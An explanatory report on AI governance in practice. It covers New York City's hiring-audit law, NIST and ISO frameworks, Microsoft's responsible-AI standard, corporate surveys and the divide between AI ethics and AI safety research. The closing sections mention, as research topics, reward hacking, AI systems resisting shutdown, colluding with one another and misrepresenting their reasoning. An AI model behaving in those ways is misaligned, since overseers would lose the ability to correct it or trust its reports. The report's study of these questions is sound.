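In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

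The Comptroller's staff first examined complaints, which the department mainly relied on. They called 311, the city's general enquiry line, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, so those calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer they were complaining about. The department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why. One reason is that people can hardly complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

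The Comptroller then rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed, and found at least 17 possible violations where the department had found one problem. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had arranged to get expert help from the city's technology office but had not consulted it when judging these cases.

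The 32 companies came from published Cornell and ACLU lists of employers with audits on their websites, so they had already done more to comply than most. The check could show whether published audits were adequate, but not how many employers should have published one and hadn't.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the department's reply. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which has an interest in the law because it produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clear instructions for complaints, train its staff, track the yearly audits, consult the technology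 office, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

The department would not commit to studying why complaints were so rare, looking for violations that nobody had reported, or fully investigating the possible violations the Comptroller had found. This weakens its claim about non-compliance, because an agency that waits for complaints, and misses most of them, will see little evidence of violations however common they are. Limited resources are a better defence, but the Comptroller's staff had found leads with little effort by searching public discrimination cases for employers and vendors that might be covered.

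Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department has that power but rarely uses it, so it could begin such investigations without the council amending the law.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had announced no major change by the summer of 2026. Its official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still showed only the version that took effect in July 2023. Its general page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no enforcement action, though it might not mention a warning letter or a small fine. The city council passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, but this only requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

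Enforcement may become stricter. The department has gained money, staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). But its main AI proposal that autumn dealt with customer service rather than hiring. The rule would make companies disclose automated customer service and let callers reach a person, according to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026).

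### Was a weak first law worth having?

Despite their findings, Wright and colleagues defend the law in part. They think its main benefit may be making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. The company that kept its tools out of New York City hiring is one example. The law also created a market for auditors and a public record of audits. Its critics have relied on that record. Gerchick and colleagues were able to discover audits based on random numbers only because the law required audit results to be published.

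However, dropping a hiring tool does not necessarily make an employer fairer. No law makes employers publish the bias of their human recruiters, so a candidate who avoids the software may face more bias from a person. One public comment on the draft rule described traditional hiring as a ten-second glance at a CV, after which nobody could explain the decision. Wright and colleagues want employers to report results for the human alternative too. Amsterdam's experience supports this, because the caseworkers who replaced Smart Check had their own biases.

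Employers also objected to the burden of the notice requirement. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told the department that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and could not process them without data analytics. It argued that waiting ten business days after giving notice would prolong staff shortages. The final rule largely met this concern by letting an employer post one general notice on its website, so that the wait applies only once. Applicants are more likely to miss a notice given this way.

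The main harm of a weak audit law is false reassurance. The law does not require companies to prove that their hiring software is free of bias, though some news outlets reported that it did when it took effect. An employer can still present its audit as such proof, and an applicant who sees the word "audited" may trust a tool more than the evidence justifies.

Several of the faults would be fairly easy to correct. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, a standard format, and a rule that employers must register an audit before using a tool. A register would stop employers from silently replacing old results. With the broader definition that Wright and colleagues propose, it would also remove most of the null compliance problem, because a missing entry would then usually mean a violation.

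A pass mark is harder to justify. Wright and colleagues suggest that a minimum impact ratio could improve the law, even if the number were arbitrary. A minimum would give the audits consequences, but introducing one while employers still decide whether the law covers them would give those with the worst results another reason to decide that it doesn't. A strict mark of 0.8 would also count the chance rejection of one person in a small group as a failure. A better first step might be to require any employer with a low ratio to explain it to the regulator and say how it will respond.

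Illinois and Connecticut have departed from New York City's model. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Local Law 144 leaves such effects to other laws. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, drew on New York City's but requires notices instead of bias audits, although notices were among the least successful parts of the New York City law. Connecticut also allows courts to consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a legal reason to measure bias. In New York City, by contrast, legal risk discourages employers from publishing what they find.

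## How risk management works inside companies: the NIST framework and Microsoft's standard

Where no law like New York's applies, companies mostly decide for themselves how to look for risks in their AI systems and what to do about them. Many borrow a framework, and a prominent American one is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023 for voluntary use. Microsoft wrote its own, more specific standard. As written, the two cover much of what went wrong in Amsterdam and with Gemini. Getting busy staff to do the work is harder. Many executives admit that their companies have skipped it, and developers may see it as paperwork.

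### Govern, map, measure and manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. The table shows one task for each, applied to the bank's loan tool.

| Function | Purpose | One task | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, roles and habits for handling risk | Document who is responsible for what | A named executive answers for the tool's errors |
| Map | Establish what the system is for and whom it may affect | Estimate how likely and how large each impact is | Analysts estimate how many creditworthy people the tool will refuse, and what a refusal costs them |
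| Measure | Test the system before and during use | Evaluate bias and record the results | Testers compare wrongful refusals between groups |
| Manage | Rank the risks and respond to them | Give staff and money to the most serious risks | The bank pays loan officers to reread borderline refusals, or withdraws the tool |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while teams can apply the other three functions to one system at a time. Most organisations would start with map once they have policies and roles in place, but NIST allows any order and expects them to repeat the work as the system and its uses change. After mapping, they should know enough to decide whether to build the system.

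Some of the tasks directly address failures in the earlier cases. NIST asks organisations to test a system in conditions similar to those where they will use it. Amsterdam developed Smart Check on mostly suspicious cases, which were unlike the ordinary applications in its pilot. NIST also asks organisations to write down the risks they will not or cannot measure. If Amsterdam's team had been required to write that nobody had checked the effect on parents, someone might have asked for the check.

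NIST states that the tasks in its framework are not a checklist, and organisations may choose among them. The govern and map functions alone contain 37 tasks. This flexibility makes sense for a framework meant to suit both a hospital and a small software company, but outsiders learn little from a company's claim to follow it. NIST also lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance.

There is little evidence on whether the NIST framework works. Swaminathan and Danks noted in *Governing Ethical Gaps in Distributed AI Development* (2024) that nobody had systematically studied whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy. NIST is now revising the framework.

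A real American bank would also face outside scrutiny. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has issued a framework that its examiners can use to evaluate banks' AI, including AI that helps decide who gets credit. OCC (2026) covers governance, testing, internal audit and independent challenge, among other topics. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, a name that President Trump has campaigned for, as described by Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

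### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Unlike the NIST framework, it is designed for certification, so an outside body can confirm that a company complies. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) explains that the certificate applies to the organisation's processes and not to any particular product. The paper compares the standard with ISO 9001, which covers quality management. A ladder factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has a procedure for dealing with defects, but the standard does not specify how much weight a ladder must hold.

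The bank could therefore hold the certificate and still use a loan tool that refuses many creditworthy people, as long as it had followed its own procedure for assessing that risk. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for each high-risk system, such as which events it must log and how the provider must document it. The EU has not accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as sufficient proof that a high-risk system complies.

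### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022. The standard covers ethics, governance, risk management and safety. Its ethics are based on six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft divides these into 17 goals, each with requirements for product teams. For example, one fairness goal covers systems that affect who gets jobs, housing, loans or healthcare. Teams have to identify groups that might do worse and minimise the differences in outcomes.

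A team that builds such a system goes through four main steps:

1. It completes an impact assessment while it is still defining the product, and reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team updates it at least once a year and before each new stage of release.
2. It reports the system to the company's Office of Responsible AI if the use is sensitive. A use is sensitive if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights.
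3. It sets criteria for release and tests the system against them.
4. It tells customers what the system can and cannot do, plans for predictable failures, and monitors the system after release.

The impact assessment is risk management, the testing and failure planning are safety work, and the approvals and the central office are governance. If Microsoft built the bank's loan tool, its use in credit decisions would trigger the second step, so the team could not treat it as ordinary software.

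Microsoft organised its first Responsible AI Transparency Report, published in 2024, around NIST's four functions. It reported that teams had submitted more than 900 cases for sensitive-use review since 2019, nearly 300 of them in 2023. These figures show that staff use the process, but the number of projects that reviews had changed or stopped would be better evidence of its influence. In the 2025 report, Microsoft described extending its risk measurement from text to images, audio and video.

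### Facial analysis, a disbanded team and military surveillance

The standard did change one decision about facial analysis. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had offered software that estimated a person's emotional state, age and gender from a photograph. In June 2022 Microsoft closed these features to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that experts do not agree on what emotions are or on whether facial expressions reveal them across cultures. The standard requires a system to be fit for its purpose, and a more accurate model would not have resolved that disagreement. Microsoft also began to require customers to apply for access to facial recognition and state what they wanted it for.

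With this decision, Microsoft took away features that customers were already using, but it made an exception for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The exception is reasonable, because a guess about a stranger's expression that can harm a job applicant in an interview can also help a blind user in conversation.

In March 2023, while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products, Microsoft laid off its entire ethics and society team as part of wider job cuts. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had already shrunk from about 30 members to seven. Former members said that colleagues read the company's principles without knowing how to apply them to a product, and that the team's job was to show them. Microsoft replied that it had kept its Office of Responsible AI and increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company.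 Both accounts can be true, because a central office can write rules and review cases without being close enough to help a designer who has a half-formed idea.

The largest known failure involved a customer's use of Azure. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using it to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. In May, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. After the report, it ordered another review, with an outside law firm. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

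Microsoft was free to cut off a government user, whereas Google and Amazon reportedly were not under their Nimbus contract. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it enforced them against a government, but only after journalists had found the evidence. Smith said the company had examined its own business records, not the customer's data, and thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself because of its privacy commitments.

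Those commitments are valuable, since few customers would want a cloud provider to read their files, but they also limit what the Responsible AI Standard can achieve. In an impact assessment, a team has to predict how people will use a system, but Unit 8200 mainly needed a large amount of storage, which need not involve an AI system. To catch such a case, Microsoft would have to examine the customer and the contract before the sale, as well as the product.

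### "Someone else's job"

Microsoft has one office that oversees the whole process, but many AI projects have no such office, and Swaminathan and Danks argue that some ethical duties then become "someone else's job". They consider a common division of labour in which one unit develops a model, a second tests it and a third handles cybersecurity. The units may be departments of one company or three separate companies. Each has a clear technical task, but NIST's functions do not match the units. Fairness, for instance, depends on the data, the model, the tests and the way people use the results. When the system discriminates, the testers can say they did not build it, and the developers can say their job was to build a working model. Contracts may settle who pays for legal damages but, according to Swaminathan and Danks, almost never cover ethical risks.

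Suppose the bank divides its loan tool in this way and requires 85% accuracy. The testers try the tool on 2,000 past loans, 1,800 of them to people born in the country and 200 to immigrants, many of whom have short credit histories. The tool gives the wrong result for 10% of the first group (180 people) and 35% of the second (70 people). It makes 250 errors in total, so its accuracy is 87.5% and it passes.

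Afterwards, the developers point out that they met the specification. The testers reply that nobody asked for results by group. The testers could not have produced those results anyway, because the cybersecurity unit had hidden the applicants' countries of birth to protect their privacy. Every unit did its job competently, and protecting applicants' privacy was admirable, but the bank now makes errors about immigrants three and a half times as often.

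Swaminathan and Danks propose that the units sign a joint accountability agreement, which would resemble a contract but assign ethical duties. Its terms would include roles, resources, standards, monitoring, and liability when a unit fails to do its part. At the bank, the agreement would name the person who chooses which groups to compare, give a tester controlled access to the hidden data, and state who can delay the launch if the gap is too large.

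NIST already asks organisations to document roles and to evaluate bias, so a bank that followed the framework fully would have no gap if its own directors could assign all the work. This is less true when three companies share the work and none has authority over the others, though Swaminathan and Danks accept that a single body coordinating the whole project could also solve the problem. Their sample division of duties gives the developers most of the govern, map and measure functions, which is a weakness because NIST advises that people other than a system's front-line developers should help to assess it.

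Some companies use a simpler remedy and appoint one person to lead on ethics in each high-impact project. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes this practice, drawing on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives. "If it's everyone's job, it's no one's job," said the head of AI governance at a financial company that does this. The lead still needs some power over the schedule. One practitioner at another organisation said that staff had no incentive to slow down and were "rewarded for shipping the model".

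### What surveys of companies show

In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results. Of those surveyed, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% admitted they could not detect unauthorised AI agents (AI systems that take actions by themselves) in their own systems. Another question found that 36% had already seen material negative effects from an AI incident, and 47% knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reports the 47% figure.

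The 47% figure is striking because executives have little reason to exaggerate their own company's rule-breaking. But with 202 respondents, the margin of error is about seven percentage points even if the sample was random, and the figure covers anything from one skipped form to a habit of ignoring reviews. EY sells governance and assurance services, so it benefits from results that worry executives, including the finding that 92% of companies that put AI through a formal assurance review discovered problems. That finding is plausible, but a reviewer who looks hard enough will find a problem in almost any system, and the percentage doesn't show how serious the problems were.

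Other commercial surveys show a similar pattern:

- A December survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY (2026) and Oxford Economics found that 41% let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).
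- In an EY poll of 500 American technology leaders, 85% put getting to market quickly ahead of AI governance, and more than half of department-level AI projects lacked formal approval or oversight, as CIO Dive reports.
- In an IBM survey, 77% of technology executives said that adoption had outpaced governance. In another survey, by the governance software company OneTrust, 96% said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project (EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) gives both figures).

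EY emphasises that organisations with connected controls were more likely to report savings from AI. The controls may have produced the savings, but well-run organisations may be better at both connecting controls and saving money with AI. The OneTrust figure is also ambiguous, because a review that never delays anything is probably not doing much, yet some delays come from duplicate forms and waiting for a committee to meet.

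Independent figures are scarce. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reports that 62% of an expert panel, assembled with the consulting firm BCG in about 2024, disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. That result records experts' opinions and does not measure how companies behave. The best academic and official evidence on behaviour comes from New York and concerns only hiring tools. Few employers there had published a bias audit, and the State Comptroller found possible violations that the city had missed. Neither finding tests EY's 47% figure, but both support the view that a written rule is weak evidence of what a company does.

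### A start-up sorts its obligations

Two field studies from 2026 examine why the work gets skipped or done superficially. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied an AI start-up that makes software for training and supporting industrial workers, with about ten developers and related staff. The company already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its products did not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case future ones did.

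In November 2025 eight employees spent 90 minutes discussing how to meet 14 requirements drawn from the Act. They placed each one on a chart according to its likely impact and the effort it would take. They rated requirements that helped users, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, as useful and fairly easy. Logging what the system does took more effort, but they also rated it highly because the developers already wanted logs for tracing errors that customers reported. The team installed one tool that served both purposes.

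Formal risk management, data governance and technical documentation were rated low impact and high effort, a category the chart labelled "Money Pit". The developers dealt with risks every day while debugging, testing and reviewing code, but they thought the formal process served auditors and did nothing for their own work. One follow-up action was to tell the team about the company's existing ISO/IEC 42001 risk management system, which shows that a company can have a certified system its developers don't know about.

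Their view has some merit, since a risk register doesn't reduce risk if nobody consults it. But auditors need records because a company can't be the only judge of its own work, and developers are not well placed to judge the value of a check on themselves. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight requires evidence, and they suggest explaining to developers how each requirement could also improve the product. After the workshop, one participant wrote that governance now seemed less like a "necessary evil". Even so, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources.

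The study is small. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so participants may have been polite about a colleague's project. An outside facilitator took independent notes to reduce this problem. The position also gave Jarvers access that few outside researchers get.

### Is there a gap between principles and practice?

The usual explanation for the gap between principles and practice is that principles are too vague to apply. An engineer who reads that a system should be fair doesn't learn which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine, where principles work better because doctors share an aim, have a long professional tradition and can lose their licence. AI developers have much less of this to help them interpret a word like "fairness".

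If vagueness is the problem, companies need more specific instructions, tools and training. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a healthcare analytics company whose teams must complete an ethics checklist before any model goes into use. The checklist is built into the same software process as the automated tests, so nobody has to remember to look for it. By contrast, a data scientist at a financial institution said they had a toolkit for measuring fairness but didn't use it, because the institution gave no guidance on when or how to do so.

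Other researchers think the idea of a "gap" between principles and practice is misleading. Ruster and Davis, who did fieldwork with three AI start-ups, argue that staff work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data, users and problems, and that their practice changes the principle in turn. On this account, staff do not receive finished principles that they then either apply or fail to apply.

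*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) develops this view through 14 interviews with people who design, study or govern AI for combating human trafficking. Commercial pressure and indifference are less convincing explanations in this field, because most people in it are committed to preventing exploitation. They still disagreed about what responsible work required. Two interviewees were both trying to protect victims but treated privacy differently. One worked on a chatbot for people who may be trapped in exploitation. It has no accounts, resets after two hours of inactivity and includes a quick-exit button, because an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The other, who investigates trafficking on the dark web, argued that exploiters have no right to privacy and wanted to use as much data as possible.

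Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear:

1. People may not perceive it. An investigator who linked visa, travel and financial records had almost nothing to say when asked whether the system could lead to profiling by nationality.
2. They may see it but judge something else more important, as when a company puts revenue ahead of harm to workers.
3. They may want to act but lack the time or authority, or they may pass the responsibility on. One developer said that ethics was a matter for whoever applies the technology.
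4. They may build a safeguard that does not last. One interviewee described tools that ended when staff left.

Each point needs a different remedy. Ethics training might help an investigator who has never considered profiling, but it would not help a researcher who already knows that a tool's users need to be involved but has no money to visit them. The study is limited because it relies on practitioners' accounts of their own work and includes no trafficking survivors, who might have raised concerns that none of the 14 mentioned.

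The two views explain different failures. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's account fits cases in which people sincerely interpret a principle differently, but not the companies in EY's survey that bypassed their own process to meet a deadline. A manager who skips a required review usually knows what the rule requires, so "gap" is a fair word for the result. Treating principles as permanently open to reinterpretation is also risky, because a company could then never break one. Google's critics, for example, relied on the fixed wording of its 2018 exclusions.

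Do-Ngoc and Carmel are more convincing about what compliance checks overlook. One team in their study was building a screening tool for workers and considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided that photographs could put the workers at too much risk. A reviewer of the finished tool would see no sign that anyone had made an ethical decision. Do-Ngoc and Carmel want teams to record the options they rejected and their reasons, because the next team might otherwise add photographs without knowing about the risk. But developers would have to write these records, and those at the start-up had put documentation in the "Money Pit".

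## How far ethics research and safety research engage each other

Companies that write standards like Microsoft's can draw on research in both AI ethics and AI safety, but researchers in the two fields seldom discuss each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh classified 95.4% of papers from the two fields as "disengaged" from the other. This is good evidence that such discussion is rare, but much weaker evidence that researchers refuse to engage with the other field, although some of the best-known have quarrelled in public.

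### How the fields grew apart

AI safety began with arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that machines more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, the social study of science and work on biased algorithms.

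In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems that repeat old inequalities. If the bank's loan tool refused too many immigrants, a safety researcher might ask what the bank had trained it to maximise, and an ethics researcher might ask who chose that target and why so many immigrants have short credit histories.

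The fields also publish in different places. Ethics researchers have had two main conferences since 2018, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) noted that safety had no independent conference, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that it still had no peer-reviewed one. Safety researchers often post preprints or write on web forums such as LessWrong, partly for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*) that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in this field.

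Many safety groups depend on donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. Coefficient Giving, the best-known of these donors, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on highly capable AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. Ethics researchers complain that this money draws attention and talent away from present harms, but some safety researchers dispute that there is an imbalance.

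The two fields also differ in their standards of evidence. Ethics researchers often audit systems already in use and document the people they harm. Safety researchers also study harms that have not happened yet, by attacking models to see how those models might fail or by making forecasts. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists forecasting and prize competitions among the practices that hold the safety community together. Ethics researchers can see a probability of catastrophe as a guess presented as a measurement, while safety researchers can see waiting for documented victims as reckless if the first disaster might be irreversible.

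*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) suggests that much of the quarrel between the two fields comes from one disagreement about facts. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, whereas ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Evidence might settle that disagreement, but it would not settle the fields' difference in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

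### The dispute over the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They warned of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that even their creators could not reliably control. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk.

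The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models by ethics researchers, as evidence that AI posed "profound risks". The researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, objected on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), accusing the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype". They blamed longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, for drawing attention away from exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws that would make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and they wanted the people affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

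Timnit Gebru complained that the letter had misinterpreted the paper, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that the letter named a speculative version of each danger and ignored the version already hurting people.

The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It called discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers "deeply concerning", pointed to its support for NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act, and described present and future harms as "not mutually exclusive challenges". In response to the charge of hype, it conceded that it might be wrong about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right.

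The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted stronger regulation, ways to identify synthetic media, and accountability for companies that cause harm, and neither wanted technology executives to make decisions about AI alone. Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because it mentioned propaganda and job losses. But it did not mention discrimination or the workers who filter disturbing text for chatbots.

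The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the danger came from the AI systems themselves or from the conduct of the companies building them, and each side's remedy did little to address the other's concern. A six-month pause in training would not have helped a worker filtering text for an existing chatbot, and publishing the training data would not stop a system that its makers could not control.

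There is little evidence that talk of existential risk has reduced the total attention paid to AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems while such talk was growing. This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments. Neither the bills nor the experiments show how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings of catastrophe.

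Some ethics researchers go further and attack the safety field's origins. Silva repeats an argument by Gebru and Émile Torres that links the field to eugenics through transhumanism, longtermism and related ideas. Bristow and colleagues report the reply that the argument lumps distinct ideas together, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The reply is right insofar as the question is whether the risk is real. The history is more relevant to Silva's other complaint, that frontier developers wrote their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the affected communities.

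### How the 2026 study sorted the papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of dealing with the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. In confrontation, researchers in one field try to discredit the other. In disengagement, they refuse to discuss the substance of the tensions. In coexistence, they present both fields' concerns side by side without examining how those concerns interact. In critical bridging, they set out the disagreements and look for problems to solve together.

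They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it has no such discussion, 2 if it has a passing mention, 3 if the discussion is a major theme and 4 if it is the central topic. Integration measures how far a paper joins the two fields' concerns. A paper scores 1 if it stays within its own field, 2 if it mixes in topics or techniques from the other, 3 if it contains an explicit argument that the concerns are connected and 4 if it presents a joint framework or method.

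A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, assigned the scores. The collection had 3,555 papers, 1,775 on ethics and 1,780 on safety, but 19 had no full text online, which left 3,536.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | 1–2 | 3–4 | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
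| Critical bridging | 3–4 | 3–4 | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Confrontation | 3–4 | 1–2 | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

(The disengagement row follows by subtraction.)

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were more likely to coexist with it or bridge the two. This fits what happened in 2023, when ethics researchers criticised the letter and the institute replied that both sets of problems mattered. But the numbers are small, with only six confrontational safety papers.

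### Silence is not refusal

The 95.4% does not match the study's own definition of disengagement, which is a deliberate refusal to engage, because the scores cannot detect a refusal. A paper on measuring bias in mortgage lending that never mentions safety research scores 1 for engagement, whether its authors dismissed the field or had no reason to mention it. The model was also told not to count use of the other field's topics or methods as engagement, so an ethics paper on training a chatbot with human feedback, a standard safety method, could still score 1.

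Specialists leave most topics out of their papers, so not mentioning the other field doesn't mean they are shunning it. The researchers did not compare the 95.4% disengagement figure with one for another pair of neighbouring fields, so they have not shown that it is unusually high. The figure also includes papers that do mention the other field. Of the ethics papers, 75% never refer to safety and another 21% refer to it but still count as disengaged. For safety papers the figures are 60% and 34%.

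The choice of papers probably raised the figure too. The ethics collection is the complete output of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the researchers started from an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). That review searched databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", added some influential preprints, and kept 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The 2026 study added work from 35 laboratories and organisations, including Google Research and Meta, and from individual researchers.

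The resulting collection contains a lot of general machine learning research. The most common safety risk in the annotations was "suboptimal modeling choices", with 282 papers, compared with 34 for AI systems resisting shutdown. Someone who studies mislabelled training images has little reason to take a position on AI ethics. A collection limited to papers about AI's effects on society would probably show more engagement between ethics and safety research.

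Sorting papers by venue also blurs the line between the fields. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI harms can make other existential risks worse. It is an early attempt to bridge the two fields, and the pause letter cites it, but it falls in the ethics collection because it appeared at AIES.

To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 that the model had first placed in a category other than disengagement, and 100 chosen at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with, and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but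 these higher figures are not an independent test because the model's reasons had influenced the revised scores.

These weaknesses hardly affect the main figure. Even if the random sample of 100 contained no errors, up to about 3% of the disengaged papers, or roughly 100, could belong in the other three modes. Moving them would lower the disengaged share only to about 92.5%, but it would increase the number of papers in the other modes by more than half, so comparisons among those modes are much less reliable.

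Roytburg and Miller tested the divide by looking at co-authorship instead. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, and only 9.5% of papers contained keywords from both. Yet 51% of researchers with at least two papers had published in both fields. An author may write one paper on fairness and another on robustness without discussing how they relate, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method would miss that author's familiarity with both fields.

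The separation that Roytburg and Miller found is also less dramatic than they suggest. A safety researcher could reach an ethics researcher within five steps through shared co-authors in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random, so the gap is real but modest. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the way researchers collaborate in general.

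### What the fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the problems in the two collections. Ethics researchers are nearly alone in studying problems such as climate inequality, software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and decisions that people cannot challenge. They are also nearly alone in involving affected people in design. Safety researchers do almost all the work on AI systems that improve themselves, collude with one another or give a misleading account of their reasoning, and on how outsiders could tamper with the reward signals from which a system learns. The two fields also share many problems but usually approach them differently.

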